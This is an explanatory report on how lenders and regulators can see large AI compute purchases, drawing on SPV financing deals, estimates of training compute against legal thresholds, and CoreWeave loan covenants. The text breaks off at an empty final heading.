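# Visibility of large AI compute purchases to lenders and regulators

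## The parties to a large compute purchase and the records each keeps

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run their models on hardware that costs billions of dollars and fills industrial buildings. The term "compute" refers to both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Few developers buy all of their compute themselves. Banks and investment funds provide money, other companies own the machines or the buildings, and each keeps records of its own part. Lenders read these records because they want to be repaid. Regulators read them to enforce export controls, protect financial stability, or oversee the risks of the most capable AI models. How much lenders and regulators can learn about a purchase depends on which company holds which record.

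### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to render images and which AI researchers began to use widely around 2010 to 2012. A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, eight in one common system from the chip designer Nvidia. A cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one task. A cluster usually sits inside one large data centre, because communication over longer distances is inefficient. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Single purchases in 2026 reach a gigawatt, about forty times as much.

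Training produces a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal values. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services answer so many requests that inference uses most AI compute overall.

The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A large cluster can finish a training run in weeks that would take a smaller one months.

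### One purchase, from chip designer to user

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced that they would finance $35 billion of computing capacity for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The deal includes most of the types of parties involved in a large compute purchase.

Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) with the chip company Broadcom, and a manufacturer then fabricates them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. The finished chips go into servers and racks. Google sells TPUs in "pods" that connect thousands of them into one system, while buyers of Nvidia chips often deal with separate server makers.

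None of the companies wanted the hardware on its own books. According to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which relays Financial Times reporting, Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy the chips. Google was already spending at record levels, and Broadcom did not want to tie up capital in chips that it resells. The bank Morgan Stanley therefore helped to set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns assets and borrows against them. The vehicle, Compute SPV, buys roughly a million TPUs with outside investors' money and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover about $30 billion of the purchase if Anthropic stops paying. The hardware will be housed at sites run by Fluidstack, a cloud company, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion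 in new Broadcom tie-up*. Four companies therefore have a part in what looks from a distance like one purchase: Broadcom resells the chips, the SPV owns them, Fluidstack operates the sites and Anthropic uses the machines. The two press accounts also describe the hardware differently, CNA as Broadcom's custom chips and The Decoder as Google's TPUs.

Anthropic leases those chips directly. More often the customer goes through a compute provider, a company that rents out clusters. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes such a case in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, is building the site and will operate it. Nvidia holds the lease on the building. The cloud company Lambda, in which Nvidia has invested, bought the chips from Nvidia and sells the computing to Anthropic. In July Hut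 8 had announced 15-year leases on the whole planned 700-megawatt campus, but described its tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company". It also disclosed the location and mentioned Nvidia chips, but did not say who would own or use them.

The chips' user may also be a customer of the company that leases them. In November 2026 Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs raised about $44 billion for Nvidia chips destined for SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier that year. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), relaying CNBC, reported that an entity named Saturn Funding Trust issues the debt and passes the money to a second entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Investors Handed SpaceX $44 Billion for AI Chips* (2026) cites a statement that the chips are meant to serve SpaceX's own computing customers, so investors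 know who pays the rent but not necessarily whose models will run on the chips. Quartz's *Elon Musk's xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure* had described a similar vehicle for xAI in October 2025.

CoreWeave, one of the largest specialised compute providers, is in the middle of the chain, and its *2025 Annual Report* describes how it buys, finances and sells computing. The company orders hardware through individual purchase orders. All its GPUs come from Nvidia because its customers' contracts require that. It leases or licenses its data centre space from third parties and does not control how they run the buildings. It borrows mainly against particular assets and backs the debt with take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. Its management software keeps compliance logs and an audit history of activity, which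 CoreWeave offers to customers as a service. Several of the big general-purpose cloud companies are both its competitors and its customers, so a customer named in its contracts may be a company that resells computing.

The table shows which records each party is likely to hold based on its role, though a particular contract can give a party more or fewer. In Texas, for instance, Nvidia knows the address because it holds the lease, which it might not if it were only the chip designer.

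| Party | Records it holds | Size | Owner | Location | User | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders, production plans, shipments | Yes, for its own chips | First buyer | Delivery address at most | Seldom | No |
| Server maker | Orders, serial numbers, delivery papers | Yes, for its own deliveries | Its direct buyer | Delivery address | Seldom | No |
| Buyer or SPV | Purchase contract, title, lease | Yes | Yes | Usually | The lessee, not the lessee's customers | No |
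| Lender | Loan agreement, list of collateral, customer contracts | Yes, for what it finances | Yes | Usually | The customer whose payments repay the loan | Seldom |
| Data centre operator | Leases, power and cooling data, access logs | Roughly, from power | Not always | Yes | The tenant | Hints from power use |
| Compute provider | Customer contracts, bills, activity logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its direct customer | In part |
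| Model developer | Training and service logs, compute bills | Yes, for what it uses | Not always | Usually | Yes | Yes |

### How much, whose, where and for what

An outsider who wants to understand a compute purchase needs to find out how much hardware exists, who owns it, where it is and what it computes. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one seldom answers another.

Different records measure a purchase in different units: a bond offer in dollars, a lease in megawatts and a delivery note in chips. Converting between them requires assumptions. TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* pointed out that the institutions behind the SpaceX financing published the sum and the chip family but not the number of processors or their prices. Deliveries should run from January to June 2027, so the debt will exist for some months before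 the cluster does. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had just over 850 megawatts of power in active use but about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, so using the contracted figure to estimate installed hardware would greatly overstate it.

A data centre's legal owner may itself be owned by other companies. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture named Beignet Investor, which is 80 percent owned by the fund manager Blue Owl and 20 percent by Meta. Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* reported that the venture issued $27 billion of bonds, which appear on its own balance sheet and not on Meta's. Meta pays rent to use the building. Someone searching for Hyperion's owner would find Beignet Investor, and would need further records to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

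Most AI development takes place on rented chips that developers access remotely, according to Sastry and colleagues. Knowing that a server is in Texas therefore does not establish which company is using it, or from which country.

The hardest thing to see from outside is what the hardware computes, since the same cluster can train a model one month and answer customers' requests the next, a flexibility CoreWeave advertises. A big cluster is also not strong evidence of a big training run. Sastry and colleagues cite 2021 estimates from Nvidia, which put inference at 80 to 90 percent of AI workloads, and from Amazon's cloud business, which put it at 90 percent. These estimates are old and come from the companies themselves, but they are a reason not to assume that every AI data centre is a training site.

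Lenders and regulators need different information. A lender needs to know who owes the money, who pays if that party fails, and what the hardware would sell for, all of which the loan terms address. It does not need to know the workload as long as the rent arrives. Mint reported that banks and fund managers were already worried in late 2025 about how such deals would perform once enthusiasm for AI cooled.

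An export-control agency has to know where the chips went and who finally uses them. The United States has barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations since October 2022, and a sale to an innocent-looking intermediary could defeat the purpose of the ban. Financial supervisors want to know who would bear the losses if AI developers stopped paying, which can be hard to find in published accounts. According to The Decoder, Google has guaranteed leases for several data centre projects and could owe up to $44 billion if every one defaulted, while its balance sheet shows a liability of $815 million. For authorities concerned with AI risk, the workload matters most, because a training run produces the new model and a large cluster may never host one. Some laws and proposals therefore base reporting duties on the size of a training run as well as the size of a cluster.

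### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 from AI companies, research institutes and universities, argue that four properties make hardware a more practical target for government oversight of AI than data, algorithms or researchers.

AI compute is detectable because training or serving a leading model takes thousands of chips, in buildings as large as several football fields, with heavy cooling and power equipment and a complicated permitting process. It is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, by disconnecting the network or the power if necessary. Nobody can control a published algorithm this way, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Compute is quantifiable too, as inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Finally, the supply chain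 is concentrated. ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC's most advanced production relies on, and Nvidia has held over 90 percent of the market for data centre GPU designs.

The argument has held up unevenly since 2024. Detection has probably become easier, because the clusters that Sastry and colleagues had in mind drew dozens of megawatts and the Texas campus will draw hundreds. But chip design is becoming less concentrated now that Google sells its TPUs to outside customers. The power to exclude lies with whoever physically holds the chips, and an SPV that legally owns a million of them may have no staff near them. On quantifiability, Sastry and colleagues themselves note that measuring a cluster's capacity is different from measuring the compute that went into a particular model, and that methods for the second are not fully standardised.

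They also say that satellite images will reveal most large data centres, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial facility, and training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot if it became practical. Most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so a big building with a big power supply may not contain an AI cluster. Finding the right building still does not identify the models inside it. They say that to do this, data centre owners would have to monitor how customers use the machines, separate AI work from other work, and report the results, which raises privacy concerns.

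## From the sum spent to the training it could support

Someone who knows only the price of a hardware purchase can estimate the largest training run that the hardware could complete in a given time. The estimate takes two steps:

Chips = money spent ÷ full cost per installed chip

Training compute in FLOP = chips × peak speed in FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × seconds

The full cost per installed chip includes its share of the server, the network and the storage. Peak speed is the figure on the maker's specification sheet. Chips run well below that speed in training, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers call the share of peak speed that the chips achieve "model FLOP utilisation".

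Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). If one chip achieves 40 percent of this for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 such chips to finish in that time, which cost roughly $1.3 billion at an assumed $40,000 each.

### Checking the inputs

The peak speed is the easiest input to confirm. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same relation in reverse to work out the cost of known training runs. They took 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s as the 16-bit peak for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so for a model trained in 8 bits they used about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

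Utilisation varies more. Patel and Nishball (2025) found in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that better software alone raised it from 34 to 54 percent on a cluster of 128 H100s during 2024. Meta achieved 41 percent when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, so 40 percent is reasonable for a large, well-run job. Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 percent for the main stages of training, partly because the H800 has slower memory and connections. They assumed 20 percent or less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores.

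The assumed price of $40,000 per chip looks high for a big buyer. Patel and Nishball put the cost of an eight-chip H100 server, including storage and networking, at $250,000 for a typical large cloud company in August 2025, or about $31,000 per chip. An upper bound on compute should use the lowest plausible price, since the same money then buys more chips. At $31,000 per chip, $1.3 billion could support about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. These prices cover only computing equipment, so a loan of the same size that also pays for a building would buy fewer chips.

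Training runs have no fixed maximum length. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, which sets a practical limit.

### The thresholds in chips and dollars

Nvidia sells the GB300, a newer chip, in racks of 72. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* reports purchase orders from August 2026 at about $5 million per rack, or about $69,000 per chip, excluding networking outside the rack. IREN, a bitcoin miner turned cloud company, expected to spend about $3.5 billion on just over 50,000 B300 chips of the same generation, or just under $70,000 each, including servers, storage, networking and labour. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*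 gave $6 million to $6.5 million per GB300 rack, so $70,000 per chip is probably at the low end.

If a GB300 has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, as before, it performs about 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 12,900 chips, or 180 racks, costing $900 million.

The table applies both calculations to the main legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and laws in California and New York use 10^26. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s for a computing cluster.

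| Threshold | H100 chips | Cost at $40,000 each | GB300 chips | Cost at $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | $130 million | 1,300 | $90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | $1.3 billion | 12,900 | $900 million |
| 10^20 FLOP/s at peak | 100,000 | $4 billion | 40,000 | $2.8 billion |

The cluster threshold is based on theoretical speed, so it does not depend on utilisation or duration. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A buyer can therefore stay well below the cluster threshold and still have enough hardware to cross the training threshold in three months.

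A cluster's rated speed also depends on the number format. *GB300 NVL72* (2026), from the server maker RDP, lists a rack at 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 1.5 × 10^16 per chip, which is six times the 16-bit speed assumed above. At the 4-bit speed, about 6,700 chips costing $470 million would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. A threshold for clusters is hard to apply consistently unless it specifies the number format.

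### How prices move the dollar figure

A legal threshold set in FLOP stays fixed, while the hardware needed to reach it usually gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year between 2023 and the end of 2025. If that continued, a training run that needed $1 billion of chips today would need about $670 million in a year and $300 million in three years. Epoch's uncertainty range of 36 to 66 percent puts the three-year figure between $220 million and $400 million. By then, an authority that looked only at purchases above $1 billion would miss many buyers able to cross the same threshold.

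However, price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Epoch's measure also uses the price of the chip alone. It multiplies speed by the number of bits, so it may count lower-precision arithmetic that a 16-bit training run does not use.

Installed prices look worse for buyers in 2026. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put the price of a rack of GB200s, the predecessor to the GB300, at $3.9 million with networking and storage, or $54,000 per chip. If the two chips are equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP required about $700 million of GB200s then and $900 million of GB300s a year later. Memory has also become much more expensive. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* put the memory in a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, at over $2 million, up from about $374,000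 in a Blackwell rack. It put the whole Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million.

Chip rents have risen too. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the older generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value, but the claim is consistent with the rack prices. Converting a threshold into dollars requires current prices, because a figure based on the long-run trend could be wrong by a wide margin in a given year.

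The number of Vera Rubin chips in SpaceX's $44 billion financing is not public, but it can be estimated from rack prices. Quotes for a Vera Rubin rack in Tom's Hardware range from $5 million to $8.8 million. If all the money went into 72-chip racks, it would buy between 360,000 and about 630,000 chips. Even 360,000 chips, each only as fast as a GB300, could perform 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is 28 times the 10^26 threshold, so the purchase could support a training run above it at either price.

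### How large the error can be

For smaller purchases it can. The next table starts from the H100 example for 10^26 FLOP and changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Chips needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 percent, 90 days, $40,000) | 32,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Price of $31,000 per chip | 32,000 | $1.0 billion |
| 54 percent utilisation | 24,000 | $950 million |
| 15 percent utilisation | 86,000 | $3.4 billion |
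| 30 days | 96,000 | $3.9 billion |
| 270 days | 11,000 | $430 million |

Training duration has the largest effect, and it is the input a purchase record reveals least about. At the low price, with 54 percent utilisation and 270 days of training, about $250 million of H100s would be enough. At $40,000 per chip, with 15 percent utilisation and 30 days, the figure is about $10 billion. To catch every purchase that could support such a run, a lender or regulator would have to set the threshold at the lower sum, which would also catch a great many ordinary data centres.

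Buying hardware also costs far more than using it for one run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the run's energy and share of the hardware's lifetime cost $40 million. A developer that rents pays something closer to the cost of use. The 32,000 H100s in the example would run for about 69 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, the developer could cross the threshold by renting them for between $100 million and $210 million.

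### Capacity and use

The result is an upper bound on what one set of chips could do in a given time. The buyer may be able to exceed it in a single training run by adding other chips that it owns or rents. The result also does not measure how the chips are actually used. They may answer customers' requests, run many small jobs or sit idle, and their owner may rent them to other companies.

OpenAI, for example, trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on one cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas, according to a company announcement carried in Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The announcement does not include how much of the cluster was used for training, or for how many days.

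The best evidence on how a developer divides its compute comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated from the filing that at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, up to 44 percent had gone to serving customers. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, so these company-wide shares cannot be applied to a particular cluster.

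OpenAI, by contrast, split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development had taken a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should spend comparable amounts on both if it can trade one against the other while keeping a model's performance the same. Anthropic's split was far from equal, although the company also said that demand exceeded its available compute, which may have held down the share used for serving.

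Before the final run that produces a released model, developers spend part of their research and development budget on experiments, artificial training data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the research compute budgets of three companies with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The final runs took 9.6 percent of the budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12 percent without that model. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

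The bound can be far higher than the compute used to train any one model. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That many H100s could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run. If, as in 2024, half of that compute goes to research and development and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs receive about a twentieth of the total, possibly split among several models.

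A growing compute budget does not guarantee a larger training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5 did.

These shares also come from a small group of companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other users run most AI chips, and the older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon, at 80 to 90 percent inference, may be more accurate for them. When a cluster's user is unknown, there is little basis for choosing between Anthropic's 27 percent and Amazon's 90 percent.

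## What lenders learn from a loan secured on AI chips

A lender that takes AI chips as security can demand the purchase orders before it pays and the serial numbers afterwards, so it doesn't need to estimate the number of chips from the price. The compute provider CoreWeave borrows against particular clusters and the customer contracts attached to them, and has made the terms of some of these loans public. The main example here is its *Credit Agreement* (2026), which it signed on 15 May with a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley and Japan's MUFG.

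The loan is a delayed-draw term loan of up to $3.1 billion, which the banks pay out in stages as the borrower meets agreed conditions. The borrower could draw money until 30 September 2026 and must repay it by 15 November 2031. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the money is mainly for GPU servers and related equipment that the company needs to fulfil certain customer contracts.

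### Before the lenders sign

The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) named CoreWeave Financing DDTL V. It may not take on unrelated business, must keep its money separate from the rest of the group's, and needs an independent manager whom the lenders approve. CoreWeave guarantees the debt. Lenders like such vehicles because they protect the lenders' claim if the parent fails. The SPV also makes the hardware easier to track, because its bank accounts and contracts concern only the equipment behind this loan. Its financial statements are less useful because CoreWeave may send those of the whole group instead.

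Morgan Stanley, the lenders' administrative agent, collects documents and passes on money and information. Before signing, the agent or its lawyers had to receive signed copies of two customer contracts and of the leases or service agreements for four data centre sites. The agent also received a financial model. The public text omits the customers' names and the site addresses, but the agent has both, so it knew before any money moved who would rent the machines and where they would be.

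The identity checks are narrower. The know-your-customer documents cover the borrower, its immediate owner and CoreWeave, and a separate certificate covers the borrower's beneficial owners. These signing conditions do not require similar documents about the two customers or anyone who buys services from them.

Lenders in the group do not all see the same documents. The agent forwards the reports and the details of each draw to every lender, but the signing conditions require only the agent or its lawyers to have the customer contracts. Banks can sell their shares of the loan to funds, though not to competitors that CoreWeave has named. A fund that buys a small share may therefore know how many servers the loan paid for without having read the customer's contract to use them.

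### Conditions for each payment

The borrower must request each draw, usually five business days ahead. In the request, it must state the number of GPU servers, identify the purchase orders and calculate the income those servers should earn under the customer contracts. For every draw after the first, the orders must also broadly match the agreement's purchase-order schedule, which the borrower can update. The lenders can therefore compare what the borrower planned to buy with what it bought. Outsiders cannot, because CoreWeave left the schedules and exhibits out of the public filing.

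The lenders advance up to 71.42 percent of the cost of the equipment and its installation, plus fees. If the whole $3.1 billion went on equipment, it would cover equipment costing about $4.3 billion. At $70,000 per GB300 chip, that would buy about 62,000 chips, which could perform about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. An outsider can make this estimate from the public text, but has to assume the type of chip and its price. The lenders have the actual orders and know how the equipment is divided between the two contracts and the four sites. The division between sites matters because chips spread across several places are not one large cluster.

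Several conditions concern the equipment and the site. The borrower must own the equipment or be about to receive title to it, and it must have been delivered to the data centre or an accessible place nearby. If another party holds title under a tax arrangement, the lenders or the borrowing group must instead have a first claim on the equipment. The data halls must have power, with enough under contract for the full term of the customer contract, and the insurance must be in force. CoreWeave has redacted one further condition. Minor equipment worth up to 5 percent of the total is exempt.

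These conditions make a draw much better evidence of real hardware than an announcement or a power contract, since a lender under this agreement would not pay for servers in a hall that had no electricity. However, a draw does not show that the servers have been installed, because servers in a nearby warehouse could meet the delivery condition before anyone had connected them.

CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 reportedly has a stricter test, under which a cluster counts only once CoreWeave has installed and tested it and the customer has accepted it in writing. The May agreement does not require written acceptance for the first draw, or for any draw for equipment that serves one of the two customers. For the other customer's equipment, later draws require it only if the borrower has failed to complete a step, redacted in the public text, by the date the customer was due to get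 access, and an email from the customer is enough. In other cases, the borrower promises only to make commercially reasonable efforts to get the customer to accept the cluster promptly.

In loan records, a customer's acceptance of a cluster is better evidence of computing capacity than a purchase order or delivery note, neither of which establishes that the cluster works or when it was ready to use. The customer has its own reasons to reject a cluster that does not work, so its acceptance is fairly independent evidence that the machines exist, run and meet the agreed specification. It also shows when a large training run could first have begun.

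### Keeping track of the hardware

Within 60 days of each draw, the borrower must give the lenders the serial numbers of the server racks it paid for. If either of two unnamed companies sends the borrower a list of the individual GPUs' serial numbers, the borrower must make commercially reasonable efforts to pass it on. The lenders are therefore guaranteed only the list of racks, which would have about 860 entries for 62,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. That list is enough to match equipment to orders and to prove which racks the lenders have a claim on. It would not be much help in detecting whether someone had removed GPUs from a rack, but a list of individual GPUs could help with that.

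The penalties suggest that the lenders value the sellers' warranties, which affect what the machines would sell for, more than the serial numbers. If the borrower fails to deliver the serial numbers, it normally has 30 days to correct this before the failure becomes an event of default, which allows the lenders to demand early repayment. It gets no extra time if it misses the deadline for transferring the warranties on equipment it received from elsewhere in the group.

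The lenders have a first claim on nearly everything the borrower owns. The borrower may not sell GPU servers outside the borrowing group, even obsolete ones, apart from certain assets covered by one of the data centre contracts. Because other companies own the buildings, the borrower must also try to get agreements that let the lenders' representatives reach the equipment if the borrower defaults.

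The borrower must report a change in its own legal name or location, and any serious damage to the equipment. The covenants do not separately require the borrower to report that a rack has moved from one approved site to another, though the regular reports may cover this. On reasonable notice, the agent can send people to visit and visually inspect the borrower's properties and financial records, and the borrower pays for one visit a year. Individual lenders gain the same right only during an event of default. A visit could confirm that the racks are there and that their serial numbers match the list, but the inspection right does not include logging in to the machines.

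The May agreement also defines an "Approved Technical Advisor", but CoreWeave redacts the name. A technical adviser is usually an engineering firm that checks a project for the lenders, and it could be their best source on what the hardware is and how well it works. The unredacted lending conditions and covenants give this adviser no task. A redacted passage or an unpublished exhibit may do so, but the definition alone does not show that an engineer inspects the clusters.

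An earlier CoreWeave loan, from July 2025, finances hardware for OpenAI and involved a specialist more clearly. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), agreed with the lenders on 31 December 2025, required monthly updates until May 2026 on items in an attached schedule. An officer had to certify any changes, and the borrower had to try to get written confirmation from its onsite construction consultant. The consultant worked for the borrower, and the lenders had to accept limits on how far they could rely on the consultant's statements.

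### Regular reports and payments

Once the May loan is running, the lenders receive a steady flow of documents.

| Document | When the borrower sends it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and installation report | Within 15 business days of the end of each month | Progress of the hardware |
| Payment report | Within 5 business days of each monthly payment date | Money spent on running costs, interest, principal and reserves |
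| Bank statements | Within two weeks of the end of each quarter | Customer payments and balances |
| Operating report | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter | Running of the service |
| Compliance certificate | Within 5 business days of sending the accounts | Actual against projected contract income, and compliance with the customer contracts |
| Notice of default | Within 3 business days of learning of it | Breaches of the loan terms |

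The borrower must also promptly report any material change to a customer contract. CoreWeave did not publish some of the exhibits, including the templates for the installation and operating reports. The operating report could include figures on how busy the machines are, since a provider that promises a certain level of service has to measure it, but the titles of the two reports are too vague to confirm this.

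Customers pay into an account that the lenders' agent can take control of. The borrower must spend the money in a fixed order: running costs, then fees, interest and principal, and only later any payment to CoreWeave. Running costs include rent and the electricity that data centres charge on to their tenants, so a lender might notice if costs fell because the machines were using less power. But the monthly payment report only has to give the amount for each step, so it may not show electricity separately from rent, insurance and taxes.

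The main financial test is the debt service coverage ratio, which compares the cash left after running costs with the interest and principal due over the same three months. It must be at least 1.35. If customers pay $200 million in three months, running costs are $50 million and $100 million of debt payments fall due, the ratio is 1.5. If customers paid less than $185 million and nothing else changed, the borrower would breach the minimum unless its owners put in more money in time. The test does not depend on what customers compute.

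Before the borrower can make certain payments to its owners, it must also have invoiced customers for a minimum share of the GPU servers that the financial model expected to be in service that month, and customers must have paid any of those invoices that were due. The public text does not show the minimum. This condition gives the lenders a rough check on how many servers are ready and billable, but a server that a customer has reserved and left idle counts the same as a busy one.

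### The contract realisation ratio

The amended 2025 loan has a test that compares billing with the original plan. It is called the contract realisation ratio:

Ratio = (amounts billed or received under the OpenAI contract + new equity) ÷ projected contract income

The borrower adds up the ratio's numerator over the latest three months, without counting the same income twice. New equity is money the owners put in. The denominator comes from a financial model that CoreWeave gave the lead banks in November 2025. Since February 2026, the ratio has had to be at least 0.85.

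The calculation is on a "net 360" basis, which in ordinary invoicing means that a bill falls due 360 days after the seller issues it. The borrower therefore compares the amounts it billed in months 1 to 3 with the cash the model projected for months 13 to 15. Lenders can learn of a shortfall this way about a year before it would appear in cash receipts.

If the model projects $300 million for the three later months, the minimum is $255 million. The table shows three possible results, in millions of dollars.

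| | On schedule | One data hall late | One data hall late, owners add money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billed to OpenAI | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| New equity | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Projected income | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With one data hall late, the borrower fails the test. An extra $15 million from the owners brings it up to the minimum, although OpenAI has no more hardware than before. Until 28 October 2026, the owners could do this as often as they liked. Since then, they have been able to use this remedy, or a similar one for other shortfalls, in at most three of any four consecutive months.

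A lender can tell billing from rescue money if it sees the separate amounts, but not from the final ratio alone. A shortfall in billing would suggest that part of the capacity had arrived late or did not work. Billing on schedule would suggest that OpenAI had roughly the capacity it ordered. The lender would not learn in either case whether OpenAI had used that capacity to train a new model, used it to answer ChatGPT users, or left it idle.

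CoreWeave may not know this in detail either. Further orders from OpenAI can count towards the loan only if they are for "bare metal" computing, where the customer directly controls the physical servers. The provider then runs fewer layers of its own software beneath the customer's work.

### Whether any clause reaches the workload

None of the May agreement's lending conditions, reporting duties or covenants expressly requires anyone to disclose what the chips compute. The clause on use of proceeds lets the borrower spend the loan on equipment for the two customer contracts, a cash reserve and transaction costs. A server bought for one of those contracts satisfies this clause whatever it runs.

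The best argument that lenders could see more rests on a general clause in the list of reports, which lets the agent make reasonable requests for further information about the operations of the borrower or the project. A lender could argue that the workload is part of operations. But the borrower can pass on only what it knows, and its customer contracts probably restrict what it may reveal. It could also object that a request is unreasonable if the answer has no bearing on repayment. The clause might support a question after a serious incident, but it is a weak basis for routine monitoring.

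The lenders know more about the direct customer than about its end users. The borrower may sell computing services only under the two main contracts, except that it can serve others with a category of equipment redacted from the public text. But the agreement's definition of services covers both a customer and "such customer's end users". If the customer resells the computing or sells access to its models, the lenders may not know who those end users are.

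Even the direct customer can change without much examination. Under one of the contracts, the lenders are treated as consenting to a replacement customer if they do not object within five business days, or if the borrower judges in good faith that the new customer is at least as creditworthy as the old one. The borrower does not need their consent at all if the change is unlikely to do serious financial harm. A cluster could therefore pass from a bank to an AI developer with no formal check except on whether the developer could pay.

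CoreWeave's contracts are mostly take-or-pay, so regular payment is good evidence that a customer has access to the hardware but poor evidence that the customer is using it. A developer might well pay for a cluster for several weeks before being ready to start a training run, and CoreWeave's lenders would see nothing unusual.

The $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave obtained in August 2026 reportedly backs capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms. The trading firms presumably want computing for financial markets, so an authority concerned with AI risk would treat them very differently from Anthropic. The lenders see all three as sources of rental income with different risks of default.

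### When a lender would need to know

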